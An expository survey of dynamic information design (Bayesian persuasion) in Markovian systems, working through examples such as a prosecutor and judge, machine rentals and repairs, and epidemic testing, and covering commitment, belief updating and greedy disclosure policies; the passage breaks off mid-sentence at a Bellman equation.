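# Dynamic information design in Markovian systems where principal and receiver both act over time

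## Persuading a receiver once, and what time adds

Information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, is the branch of game theory that studies how one party, the principal, can influence another, the receiver, by choosing what she learns. The receiver then does whatever suits her best. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, contrasts it with mechanism design, the theory behind auctions and contracts, in which the designer chooses the rules of the game and takes the players' information as given. An information designer can change only the information. For example, a school does information design when it issues only coarse grades so that employers cannot tell its good graduates from its excellent ones.

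In the dynamic version, the principal makes this choice repeatedly as the system changes, and the receiver's actions may affect how it changes. In *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, Tang and Subramanian (2024) give the example of a health authority in an epidemic. The authority runs tests and publishes the results, people decide whether to wear masks, and their decisions alter the infection rates that the next round of tests will measure. Most of the tools for such problems come from the single-period case.

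### The prosecutor and the judge

The world is in one of finitely many states. Principal and receiver do not know which, and they start from the same prior, a probability distribution over the states. The principal chooses an experiment: a rule π(s | ω) that gives the probability of each signal s in each state ω. The receiver sees which experiment he chose and which signal came out, and she turns her prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

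posterior(ω) = prior(ω) × π(s | ω) ÷ Σ prior(ω′) × π(s | ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

She then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. If two actions tie, the usual convention is that she takes the one the principal prefers. (Papers in economics often call the experiment itself a "signal" and its outcome a "signal realization".)

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which forensic tests, which witnesses) and must by law report the full outcome.

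With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that uncovers the whole truth leads to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor reveals only part of the truth. It always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise. The probability of a "guilty" signal is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that 0.6 comes from guilty defendants, so after a "guilty" signal the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

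No experiment can do better, because the judge convicts only at beliefs of 0.5 or more and her beliefs must average 0.3, so she can convict at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. Her verdict is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor's best experiment therefore has no value to her, which starts to matter once she has a reason to look forward to the next experiment.

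### Splitting the prior

The bound used one property of Bayes' rule: posteriors, weighted by how often they arise, average back to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction. Take any list of posteriors μ_s with probabilities τ_s whose average is the prior μ₀. The experiment

π(s | ω) = μ_s(ω) × τ_s ÷ μ₀(ω)

produces it. In each state these numbers add up to one, precisely because the posteriors average to the prior, and when the receiver applies Bayes' rule to signal s she arrives at μ_s. For the prosecutor the list is a belief of 0 with probability 0.4 and a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6. Putting the latter into the formula for an innocent defendant gives 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

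So the principal can choose directly how to split the prior, without considering experiments. Let v(μ) be his expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. If he splits the prior into two posteriors, his average payoff is the height, directly above the prior, of the straight line joining the two points on the graph of v. His best payoff is the greatest height that any such line reaches there (with more states, he may need more than two points). Repeating this for every possible prior gives the concave closure of v, the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v. In the courtroom example, it is 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so at 0.3 it equals 0.6.

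The principal should reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if it is convex. With two or three states, one can find the best experiment by drawing v and its concave closure. With more states, Kamenica notes, the concave closure still yields general properties of the best experiment but no longer directly gives the solution.

This solution depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the prosecutor cannot hide or alter a result after seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but note that it roughly holds in some settings, such as clinical trials that a drug company must register in advance. They also prove that no other form of communication would give the principal more, so the concave closure is an upper bound even when he cannot commit in this way. The second assumption is that the prosecutor and judge share a prior, and a small difference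 can undo the solution. If the judge's prior is 0.29, the same investigation leaves her belief in guilt at about 0.488 after a "guilty" signal, so she acquits everyone. Li and Lin (2025) start from this difficulty in *Learning to Design Information*, where the principal does not know what the receiver believes.

### An older root in arms control

The method is some forty years older than the courtroom example. Between 1966 and 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employed a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Kamenica recounts that they worried the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from how the Americans negotiated. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a repeated game with incomplete information. Chance picks one of several zero-sum games, only one player learns which, and the two then play it repeatedly. The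 uninformed player sees her opponent's moves but not her own payoffs, so whenever the informed player uses what he knows, he reveals some of it to her.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with two equally likely games, a and b. If the informed player acts openly on his knowledge, he can secure only 0 per round in the long run, and if he ignores it he also gets 0. He does better by revealing part of what he knows. At the outset he picks one of his two moves, the top row with probability 3/4 in game a and 1/4 in game b, and plays it in every round. His opponent's belief in a moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there, and at both of those beliefs the informed player can secure 1 per round. Aumann and Maschler proved that, in general, the value of the infinitely repeated game is the concave closure of u, where u(p) is what the informed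 player can secure at belief p while revealing nothing. Sorin, reviewing the 1995 book that finally published their reports, traces the theorem to the same splitting argument. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) have since shown that the formula also gives the amount the informed player can guarantee for a wide class of long-run payoffs beyond the average.

Aumann and Maschler's model closely matches the prosecutor example because the opening moves of an infinitely repeated game don't affect the average payoff, so they can serve purely as signals. But in their model, chance picks the game once, at the start, and the state never changes after that.

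### Systems that move

In a controlled Markov process, the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process adds a payoff for each state and action, and a decision-maker who observes the state and chooses actions to maximize the total payoff.

Take a machine that is either good or bad. Each period its operator runs it or repairs it. A run earns 1 if the machine is good and nothing if it is bad. A good machine breaks during a run with probability 0.2, and a bad one stays bad. A repair costs 0.1, takes up the whole period and leaves the machine good. With three periods to go, she can work backwards:

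| | Machine good | Machine bad |
|---|---|---|
| Period 3 | run: 1 | run: 0 |
| Period 2 | run: 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 | repair: −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 |
| Period 1 | run: 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 2.62 | repair: −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7 |

Each entry is the highest possible sum of today's payoff and the expected value of tomorrow's state. If the process never ends, the same idea gives the Bellman equation, V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)]. Here R is the payoff, P is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one.

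This operator is far-sighted, meaning she maximises her total payoff. A myopic operator maximises only her current period's payoff, so she would never repair, because a repair costs 0.1 today and a run costs nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses the myopic receiver to model crowds of users who each appear only once. Much of the literature assumes a myopic receiver because she is far easier to analyse.

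Suppose the operator cannot see the state and learns about it only from a principal's experiments. Her belief p that the machine is good then changes twice each period. First, the signal splits it into posteriors, as in the courtroom example. Then her action shifts it, to 0.8p after a run and to 1 after a repair. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, describes the same split and shift for a system that nobody controls, and observes that if the principal puts no weight on the future, his problem is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

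With two players, the theory also needs a solution concept. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief after every possible history. Each strategy must be optimal from every history onwards, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule after any event that had positive probability. So neither player can gain from a threat that he would not want to carry out.

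In a Stackelberg (leader-follower) equilibrium, by contrast, the leader announces and commits to a strategy for the entire game. The follower plays her best response, which the leader anticipates when choosing his strategy. He can therefore make promises or threats that he would rather not carry out when the time comes. In the one-period problem, the two notions give the principal the same value because he has no later moves to commit to.

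### What changes with a second period

Extra periods make no difference if the state and the available actions stay the same and nobody cares when the receiver acts. Any sequence of experiments then ends in some split of the prior, which the principal could produce in the first period. Otherwise, as Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020) explain in *Dynamic Information Design*, each disclosure affects what the receiver knows later, and the prospect of it affects her earlier decisions through what she expects to gain.

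The forward effect arises even with a myopic receiver. Suppose the principal rents out the machine for two days, to a different customer each day, at a price of 0.5. The machine cannot be repaired, and if it is good on the first day, it breaks before the second with probability 0.2, whether or not it is used. A customer rents if her belief that it is good is at least 0.5. The belief starts at 0.6, and the second customer knows everything the first one knew. If the principal stays silent on the first day, he rents out the machine for certain. The belief then falls to 0.48, and on the second day he can use the courtroom split to rent it out with probability 0.96. If he instead reveals the state on the first day, he rents it out with probability 0.6 each day. Revealing the state therefore lowers his expected number of rentals by 0.4 on the first day and 0.36 on the second.

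That later loss arises because, when nobody's actions affect the system, the principal's best payoff from tomorrow on is a concave function of tomorrow's belief. A signal today spreads that belief out, which either lowers the function's average or leaves it unchanged. The prosecutor could make the judge certain of innocence without losing anything later because he would never have to persuade her again.

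The backward effect requires a far-sighted receiver whose action today affects later periods. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) studies a game in which the principal never observes the receiver's action and that action cannot influence later play, so the receiver's myopic choice is optimal in every period.

Suppose the operator of the repairable machine starts the three periods with a belief of 0.6 and finds out her earnings only at the end. The principal is the manufacturer, who earns 1 for every run and can conduct an experiment only at the start of period 2. If she repairs today, she can expect 1.7 in all. If she runs today and learns nothing afterwards, her belief drops to 0.48, her best move in period 2 is to repair, and her total is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so she repairs today. If she can count on learning the true state in period 2, running today is worth 0.6 + 0.48 × 1.8 + 0.52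 × 0.9, or about 1.93, so the promise of later information leads her to run instead. The manufacturer gains too, with 2.48 expected runs instead of 2.

Kamenica describes the same mechanism in a model by Ely and Szydlowski, in which an employee does not know how much work a promotion will take. The firm uses the prospect of telling her later to motivate her to work now.

Once period 2 arrives, however, the period 1 run has already happened, and full disclosure is no longer the manufacturer's best experiment. In period 2 the operator, like the judge, runs the machine if her belief is at least 0.5, so he would rather split 0.48 into 0 and 0.5, which raises the probability of a run from 0.48 to 0.96. Like the prosecutor's experiment for the judge, this one is worth nothing to her, since she expects 0.9 from period 2 on, the same as with no information. If she foresees this, she repairs the machine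 in period 1 and he is back to two runs, unless he can commit in period 1 to what he will disclose in period 2.

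## The game: who moves, who sees what, who is bound

The manufacturer in the last example would have gained from a promise about period 2, but he could not make it binding. Tang and Subramanian study a general game with the same restriction, which they call the signal-picking game. In each period the principal commits only to that period's experiment. Both players look ahead, and the receiver's actions change the system.

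### The four steps of a period

The game lasts T periods. In period t the system is in a state X_t, one of finitely many, and the receiver chooses an action U_t, also from a finite set. The transition rule P_t(y | x, u) gives the probability that the next state is y if the current state is x and she takes action u. Both players know this rule, and they share a prior over the first state. An experiment, written σ_t(m | x) from here on, gives the probability of each signal m in each state x. Every period then runs as follows:

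1. The principal chooses an experiment σ_t and announces it.
2. Chance draws a signal m_t with the announced probabilities, and both players see it.
3. The receiver takes her action.
4. The system moves to its next state according to P_t.

In the public-health illustration, the state could be whether infections in a city are high or low. At the start of each week, the health authority announces whom it will test and how often the tests are wrong, then publishes the result before people decide whether to wear masks. The model treats the public as a single receiver.

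In each period, the principal earns r_t^A(X_t, U_t) and the receiver earns r_t^B(X_t, U_t). Each maximises the expected sum of their own payoffs over all T periods. Both know the two payoff functions but do not see the payoffs during the game, because those would reveal information about the state. Neither payoff depends directly on the experiment, so the principal cares about information only because it changes what the receiver does. With T = 1, this is the game between the prosecutor and the judge.

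### Why both players hold the same belief

Most work on dynamic information design assumes that the principal knows the state and decides how much of it to reveal. In the signal-picking game, the principal does not know the state either, partly to make the model more realistic. During an epidemic, for example, the authority has only estimates of how far the disease has spread.

There is also a mathematical reason to assume that the authority chooses a test without knowing whether infections are high. If it already knew, its choice could itself be a clue, and people would have to work out which test an authority with bad news would pick. Tang and Subramanian point out that when the principal has private information and infinitely many possible moves (an experiment can use any probabilities), proving that an equilibrium exists is hard, and there may not be one.

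The rules also require the principal to announce the design and result of each experiment truthfully. By the time the receiver acts, both players have therefore seen the same experiments, signals and past actions. Since they started from the same prior, they hold the same belief. The principal's only advantage is that he chooses the experiments, and he can keep information from the receiver only by not learning it himself.

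*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that being able to run extra experiments in private can leave the principal worse off. In this one-off game, he publicly commits to an experiment, but he can then run more privately and publish only the results he likes. The receiver does not know how many more he can run. If she is uncertain enough about this, and he would sometimes gain from selective disclosure after running his best experiment under full commitment, then no equilibrium gives him the payoff he could get if he were unable to run the extra experiments.

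### Two updates per period

Let μ_t be the shared belief at the start of period t, and ν_t the shared belief after the signal is revealed. Bayes' rule turns μ_t into ν_t, as it turned the judge's prior into her posterior.

After action u, the transition rule carries the belief forward:

μ_{t+1}(y) = Σ ν_t(x) × P_t(y | x, u), where the sum runs over all states x.

Suppose people think that infections are equally likely to be high or low, and the authority's test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time in either state. If people wear masks, high infections stay high with probability 0.5 and low infections become high with probability 0.1. Without masks, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. The belief that infections are high then moves like this:

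| Test result | Belief after the result | Next week's belief, with masks | Next week's belief, without masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| "Low" | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The second update is linear because the receiver's action changes the system without revealing anything about it. If ν is the belief after the test, next week's belief is 0.1 + 0.4ν with masks and 0.3 + 0.6ν without them. Tang and Subramanian rely on this linearity when they compute an equilibrium by working backwards from the last period.

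The linearity disappears once the receiver can learn from her own payoffs. Vasal's (2020) technical note, also called *Dynamic Information Design*, studies a receiver who sees her payoff after each action. Because the payoff depends on the state, it acts as a second signal, and she has to apply Bayes' rule again before carrying her belief into the next period.

### Why the strategies drop out

In most games with hidden information, a player who sees her opponent move has to ask why he made that move. The receiver in the signal-picking game doesn't need to. Suppose that after some history h, the principal's strategy picks experiment σ with probability g(σ | h). Written out in full, Bayes' rule is

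ν(x) = μ(x) × g(σ | h) × σ(m | x) ÷ Σ μ(x′) × g(σ | h) × σ(m | x′), where the sum runs over all states x′.

The principal does not know the state, so his choice cannot depend on it, and the factor g(σ | h) is the same in every term and cancels. The receiver does not know the state either, so the probability of her action also cancels. That leaves only the announced experiment and the transition rule, which both players know. Tang and Subramanian prove, period by period, that beliefs computed this way are correct whatever strategies the two players use. Even if the principal announces an experiment the receiver never expected, she only has to update using its announced probabilities.

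This would fail if the authority could hide results, because people's belief after a silence would depend on the strategy they attribute to the authority. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and the authority publishes nothing one week. If people think it ran no test, their belief stays at 0.5. If they think it always runs the 80 per cent test but hides "low" results to keep masks on, they will read silence as "low", and their belief falls to 0.2. If they think it runs the test half the time and hides "low" results, their belief falls to 0.4.

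*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers an objection to this line of reasoning. In its model, the principal does not see the state, but he can run several experiments and choose which to disclose. The objection is that if he discloses an experiment the receiver did not expect, she should learn only what the experiment itself contains, because he knew nothing when he chose it. The paper answers that the surprise may also change her estimate of how many experiments he ran, and so her view of what he is hiding.

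*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) defines the general property, which it calls strategy independence of beliefs. A game has this property if, at every point, the information both players share implies the same belief about the state and each player's private information, whichever past strategies could have led there. The signal-picking game has it because neither player has private information when the receiver acts. Other games can easily lack it. For example, the property holds when two players share their observations and actions with a delay of one period, but not when the delay is longer.

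Nayyar and colleagues see the dependence of beliefs on strategies as the main obstacle to backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last period. Solving the last period requires knowing what the players believe when they reach it. If those beliefs depend on how they played earlier, and their earlier play depends on what they expect to happen in the last period, neither can be worked out first. When beliefs do not depend on strategies, one can solve the last period separately for every possible belief and then move to the period before it.

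It also means that the players can forget most of what has happened. Even if the authority ran the same test every week, two possible results and two possible responses would produce more than a million histories in ten weeks. The belief is a single number, and Tang and Subramanian note that a player can update it using only last week's belief and this week's news. The player cannot reconstruct the history from the belief. In the table above, a "high" result followed by masks and a "low" result followed by no masks both lead to a belief of 0.42.

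An authority with a belief-based strategy would run the same test the following week whether people had worn masks or refused, as long as the belief was the same. It can therefore reward people for wearing masks, or punish them for refusing, only through the effect of their choice on the belief. A principal who wants to use rewards and punishments has to remember what the receiver did and convince her in advance that he will follow through.

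### What the principal can promise

Models differ widely in how far the principal can bind himself, but in all the versions discussed here the receiver freely chooses her action in every period.

Under full commitment, the principal announces a disclosure plan for the entire horizon before the game begins and cannot depart from it later. The plan may depend on events during the game, including the receiver's actions. In Farhadi and Teneketzis's version, he must fix the plan before he sees the state. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) extends the idea to a principal who can also offer the receiver money. In that setting, there is always an optimal plan in which he pays her only after he has committed to reveal the state from that point on.

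Under sequential commitment, he binds himself only to the current experiment. He must run it as announced and publish the result, but next period he is free to choose whatever suits him then. Tang and Subramanian modelled their game on one from mechanism design by Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*. There, a designer can commit to the terms that he offers today but not to the ones he will offer later, like a seller who cannot promise never to lower his price. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, make a similar assumption about someone who discloses information to influence when a decision-maker acts. (In their terminology, "principal" means the decision-maker.)

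Without commitment, the principal sees the state, or the result of an experiment, and then sends whatever message he likes. Game theorists call this cheap talk.

In the repairable-machine example, the manufacturer can persuade the operator to run the machine in period 1 only if he has full commitment. With sequential commitment, he would still have a good chance of getting a second run in period 2 if she had run the machine in period 1 anyway. With no commitment, he cannot persuade her. He always wants her to run the machine, so he would report that it is good whatever he found. She would know this, ignore him and repair the machine.

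Tang and Subramanian chose sequential commitment partly to rule out threats. They argue that an online map service should not be able to threaten to withhold its service from a driver who refuses the recommended route.

### Other versions of the game

The main alternatives to the signal-picking game differ from it in both who sees the state and what the principal can promise. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a principal who privately watches a changing system and sends messages to someone who acts on them. In Farhadi and Teneketzis's model, the system starts out good and may turn bad permanently. The receiver wants to detect the change as accurately as possible, and the principal wants to delay that detection.

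| Model | Who sees the state | Do actions move the state? | Receiver | What binds the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Subramanian | Nobody | Yes | Far-sighted | The current experiment |
| Ely | The principal | No | Myopic | The whole plan |
| Farhadi and Teneketzis | The principal | No | Far-sighted | The whole plan |
| *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* | The principal | No | Does best by acting myopically | Nothing |
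| Vasal | The principal; the receiver sees her past payoffs | Yes | Far-sighted | Nothing in one version, the whole plan in the other |
| Gan and colleagues | Both, but only the principal sees an extra parameter | Yes | Myopic or far-sighted | The whole plan |

When the principal sees the state, his power to commit also determines how the receiver forms her beliefs. If he fixes his plan before he sees anything, the plan itself reveals nothing about the state, and she can apply Bayes' rule to it as she would to a public experiment. This is why, in Ely's model, the principal's payoff can depend only on the receiver's current belief even though the principal knows the actual state, as *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) summarises the result.

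Without commitment, the formula for the receiver's belief has the same form. In Vasal's model, the principal sends signal s in state x with probability γ(s | x), and γ replaces the announced experiment σ in the formula. The principal never has to announce γ or stick to it, so the receiver can only infer it from what would be in his interest. What is in his interest depends on how she will interpret his signals, so Vasal has to solve for the principal's rule and the receiver's beliefs together.

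In Gan and colleagues' model, by contrast, both players see the state, but only the principal sees an extra parameter, which is drawn anew each period from a distribution both players know. In a navigation app, for instance, the state could be the driver's location and the parameter the current traffic. The parameter affects the players' payoffs but not how the state changes, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out. The same paper contrasts this with Markov signaling games, in which only the principal sees the state, so he also knows more than the receiver about the system's future states.

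In Gan and colleagues' model, the driver cannot infer anything about tomorrow's traffic from what she learns about today's. The principal can therefore reveal as much as he likes today without giving away any information he will have tomorrow. In the machine-rental example, by contrast, revealing the machine's condition on the first day made the second customer harder to persuade.

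## A receiver who looks only at the present

Promises about later information have no effect on a myopic receiver. Her choice depends only on what she believes at that moment, so the principal can predict it exactly. He therefore faces a single-agent control problem in which he controls her belief.

A myopic receiver still applies Bayes' rule to everything she sees, including silence. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness*, instead study investors who believe a company's latest report, as long as this serves them at least as well on average as ignoring all reports. The company cannot lie, but it can choose how often to report good and bad news. It does best by reporting bad news just often enough that investors keep believing its reports, and using the rest of its reporting budget for good news. Gundogan and Bastopcu note that an investor who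 tracked her belief would draw conclusions from a long silence, which would weaken the company's influence.

### Ely's recursion

As before, μ is the receiver's belief before the period's signal and ν is her belief after it. Let f(ν) be her belief at the start of the next period if she ends this one at ν, and let u(ν) be what the principal earns when the receiver acts on ν.

In each period he splits μ into posteriors. A posterior ν earns him u(ν) today and leaves him with the belief f(ν) tomorrow. His best payoff V therefore satisfies

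V(μ) = max over splits of μ of the average of (1 − δ)u(ν) + δV(f(ν)).

Here δ is the discount factor, and the weight 1 − δ turns V into an average payoff per period. Since the best average over all splits of μ is the concave closure at μ, Ely writes the equation as

V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V ∘ f)],

where "cav" stands for the concave closure and V ∘ f is the value of the belief one step later. The principal uses the geometry of the courtroom example on a different function.

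V appears on both sides, but one can find it by starting with any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly using the result as the next guess. Ely proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Shaiderman adds that some optimal plan chooses each split from the current belief alone, with no more posteriors than there are states.

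Ely's principal commits to his whole plan at the start, but he needs less commitment when the receiver is myopic. Promises about later periods do not affect her earlier actions, so he has no reason to depart from the plan when those periods arrive. If he runs public experiments on a system he cannot see, as in the signal-picking game, he only needs to commit to one experiment at a time. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, independently arrived at the same control problem. They assume only that the receiver knows the principal's disclosure rule for the current round.

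### A machine that breaks down

Suppose the rental machine from before is now new and there is no last day. Before each day's rental, a working machine breaks down with probability 0.2, and a broken machine stays broken. The belief is now the probability that the machine is broken, and customers rent if it is at most 0.5. Each customer knows what the earlier ones knew, and the principal earns 1 per rental.

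If he says nothing, a belief of ν becomes ν + 0.2(1 − ν) the next day. The belief is then 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 on the first three days, and he rents out the machine each day. If he also said nothing on day 4, the belief would reach 0.590 and the customer would refuse. He therefore splits 0.590 into 0.5 and 1 by revealing a breakdown with total probability 0.181. If the machine has broken down, he says so with probability 0.306, and if it works, he never reports a breakdown. A customer who hears nothing lowers her belief to 0.5 and rents.

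The belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6 overnight. From day 5, he reveals a breakdown with probability 0.2 each day, so the belief returns to 0.5 if he stays silent.

| Day | Belief if he never discloses anything | Chance that he reveals a breakdown today, if he has not yet done so | Chance of a rental under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
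| 5 | 0.672 | 0.2 | 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.738 | 0.2 | 0.524 |

No other plan does better on any single day. Whatever the principal disclosed earlier, the probability a customer assigns to the machine working must average 0.4096 on day 4. She rents only if that probability is at least 0.5, which can happen at most 0.4096 ÷ 0.5 = 81.9 per cent of the time. This is the same kind of bound as in the courtroom example. The plan reaches the bound for each day, so it is optimal for every discount factor. Renault and colleagues prove that such a daily bound holds for any Markov chain whose transitions don't depend on anyone's actions, although in other problems it may not be possible to reach the bound every day.

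The plan brings in 7.1 rentals on average. Revealing every breakdown at once would bring in 4, and permanent silence 3.

Ely's own example is a worker who stops to check her email once she thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. Her employer wants her to keep working and controls the beep that announces new messages. In this continuous-time version, the best plan is to sound the beep after a fixed delay. *Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) explains that this works because a worker who hears no beep knows only that no message had arrived as of that long ago, so her belief stays at the threshold for checking. The rental machine behaves in almost the same way. If the principal reported every breakdown exactly three days late, he would average 7 rentals.

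Ely also considers systems that recover. Suppose a broken machine starts working again with probability 0.1 each night. The day after a customer learns that it is broken, the belief that it is still broken has dropped from 1 to 0.9, and the principal can start persuading again. He splits 0.9 into 1 and 0.5 with a message that the machine may be working. He always sends it if the machine works, and one time in nine if it does not. He therefore sends half of these messages while the machine is still broken, and customers rent after every one.

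### When the greedy policy is optimal

In these examples the principal always takes the highest payoff available today and discloses no more than he must to get it. Renault and colleagues call this the greedy policy. They study an adviser who earns a fee each time an investor makes a risky investment. She invests whenever her expected profit is at least zero. If she would invest anyway, the greedy adviser says nothing. Otherwise he splits her belief in the way that makes her most likely to invest today. How he splits a given belief doesn't depend on the discount factor or the transition probabilities, though he needs the transition probabilities to track her belief.

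It is always optimal for him to stay silent while she is already investing, because he can save any information for tomorrow. The choice is harder when she would not invest, because disclosing something earns him fees today but can lose him fees later, as in the two-day rental example.

Renault and colleagues prove that with two states, the greedy policy is optimal whatever the initial belief, the transition probabilities and the adviser's patience. With more states, they focus on systems where the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it from a fixed distribution. The greedy policy is still optimal if the investor's initial belief equals that distribution. For any other initial belief, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy and stays so. With three states, the greedy policy is also optimal from the start if investing loses money in only one state, or if investing would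 be worthwhile on average under the fixed distribution.

In a numerical version of their three-state counterexample, the investment earns 1 in a boom, loses 1 in a crash and loses about 0.01 in a flat market. The investor puts the probability of a boom at 0.02 and of a crash at 0.98. Each period, the market goes flat with probability one half, and once flat, it stays flat.

To get her to invest today, the adviser must send a message that leaves her believing a boom is at least as likely as a crash. She then invests in 4 per cent of cases. In the other 96 per cent, she becomes certain of a crash and he can never persuade her again.

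If he waits one period instead, the boom probability falls to 0.01, but half of the total probability is now on the flat market. One unit of boom probability can offset 99 units of flat-market probability, so he can get her to invest with probability 0.505. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting earns him at least twice as much as the greedy policy. Renault and colleagues acknowledge that the example uses fairly extreme numbers.

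The greedy policy can also fail with two states if the receiver has more than two actions. Ely gives the worker a third level of effort, full concentration, which she chooses only when she is certain that no email is waiting. The best policy then starts with messages that sometimes keep her certain, followed by a period of silence and then delayed beeps.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find a more general pattern in a model where the quality of a winemaker's wine rises and falls with the local climate. Customers buy more cases each time their belief that the wine is good passes a threshold, but each further threshold adds less to the winemaker's payoff. When periods are very short, his best policy depends on whether customers' belief is above or below its long-run level, which it would drift towards if he said nothing.

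Below that level, the greedy policy is optimal. The winemaker keeps splitting the belief between the two nearest steps, which earns more than silence in the meantime and reaches the higher step sooner in discounted terms. Above the long-run level, the belief drifts down, so reaching the next step down quickly is bad for him. If the belief is just above a step, he stays silent to slow its fall. If it is close to the step above, the immediate gain from reaching that step outweighs the faster decline, and he splits the belief between that step and a cutoff below it.

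### What patience is worth

A more patient principal puts more weight on later periods, when his earlier disclosures limit what he can do. In December 2025, Shaiderman proved that if the system starts from an invariant distribution, one that the system's own movement leaves unchanged, the principal's average payoff V never rises as he becomes more patient (as δ grows), however many states and actions there are.

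The proof uses a version of the problem in which the receiver's memory is erased at random times. After each erasure, her belief returns to the invariant distribution and the principal's problem restarts. Rarer erasures correspond to a more patient principal. An adversary who could add erasures could always reproduce the problem of a less patient principal, so the more patient one cannot be better off.

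Patience may also make no difference. The recovering machine is broken two-thirds of the time in the long run. If customers initially believe it is broken with probability 2/3, the greedy policy leads to a rental with probability 2/3 every day, so V is 2/3 for every δ.

It does make a difference when the system tends to alternate. Suppose the machine changes from working to broken, or back, with probability 0.9 each night, and customers rent only if they are at least 60 per cent sure that it works. They start at 50 per cent. A principal who cares only about the first day gets a rental with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. But whenever he convinces a customer that the machine is broken, the next day's customer is 90 per cent sure that it works, which is more than the 60 per cent he needs. Beliefs must average 50 per cent in the long run, so this excess means he can persuade customers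 less often on other days. The greedy policy is still optimal, but it rents out the machine only two-thirds of the time in the long run.

The starting belief matters here. If customers know at the start that the recovering machine is broken, the principal earns nothing on the first day and does better if he is patient. An earlier theorem by Lehrer and Shaiderman covers such cases for systems that can eventually get from any state to any other. When the receiver knows the initial state, the average of V over initial states, weighted by the invariant distribution, never falls as δ grows. For the recovering machine, this average rises from 1/3 towards 2/3.

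If the system also has no fixed cycle, V approaches the same long-run value from every starting belief. Shaiderman combines the two theorems to show that the gap between V and this value is at most a constant times (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)) when δ is close to 1. Nobody has established whether this bound is the best possible.

### When the receiver's actions move the system

So far the receiver's actions have not affected how the system evolves. If her action a(ν) does affect it, f(ν) in Ely's recursion becomes f(ν, a(ν)) and nothing else changes. But a(ν) jumps wherever she switches from one action to another, so tomorrow's value need no longer be a concave function of today's posterior, and the argument for withholding information until tomorrow fails. Suppose a principal earns 1 whenever a working machine runs, and the receiver repairs the machine if she knows it is broken and otherwise runs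 it. Revealing a fault does not reduce his payoff today, since a broken machine produces nothing, and it gives him a working machine tomorrow.

The recursion also covers infinitely many beliefs. Gan and colleagues avoid this because in their model both players see the state s, and only the extra parameter θ is hidden from the receiver. Her belief about θ starts from the same distribution μ_s whenever the system is in state s, so the principal plans for only finitely many situations.

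They first show that the principal loses nothing by sending only recommended actions, because he can merge all the signals that lead to the same action. In state s, let x(θ, a) be the joint probability that the parameter is θ and he recommends a. For every θ, these numbers must be non-negative and add up to μ_s(θ) across the actions. Obedience requires, for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

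Σ x(θ, a) × [r^B(s, θ, a) − r^B(s, θ, b)] ≥ 0, where the sum runs over all parameters θ.

As before, r^A is the principal's payoff and r^B the receiver's. These conditions are linear in x. Because the receiver is myopic, they do not depend on what the principal does in other states or later periods.

He can now act as if he were choosing x himself, from the set of obedient joint distributions. His choice earns Σ x(θ, a) r^A(s, θ, a) today, and the system moves to s′ with probability Σ x(θ, a) P(s, a, s′), with both sums over θ and a. This is a standard Markov decision process in which each "action" is a joint distribution. Its Bellman equation is

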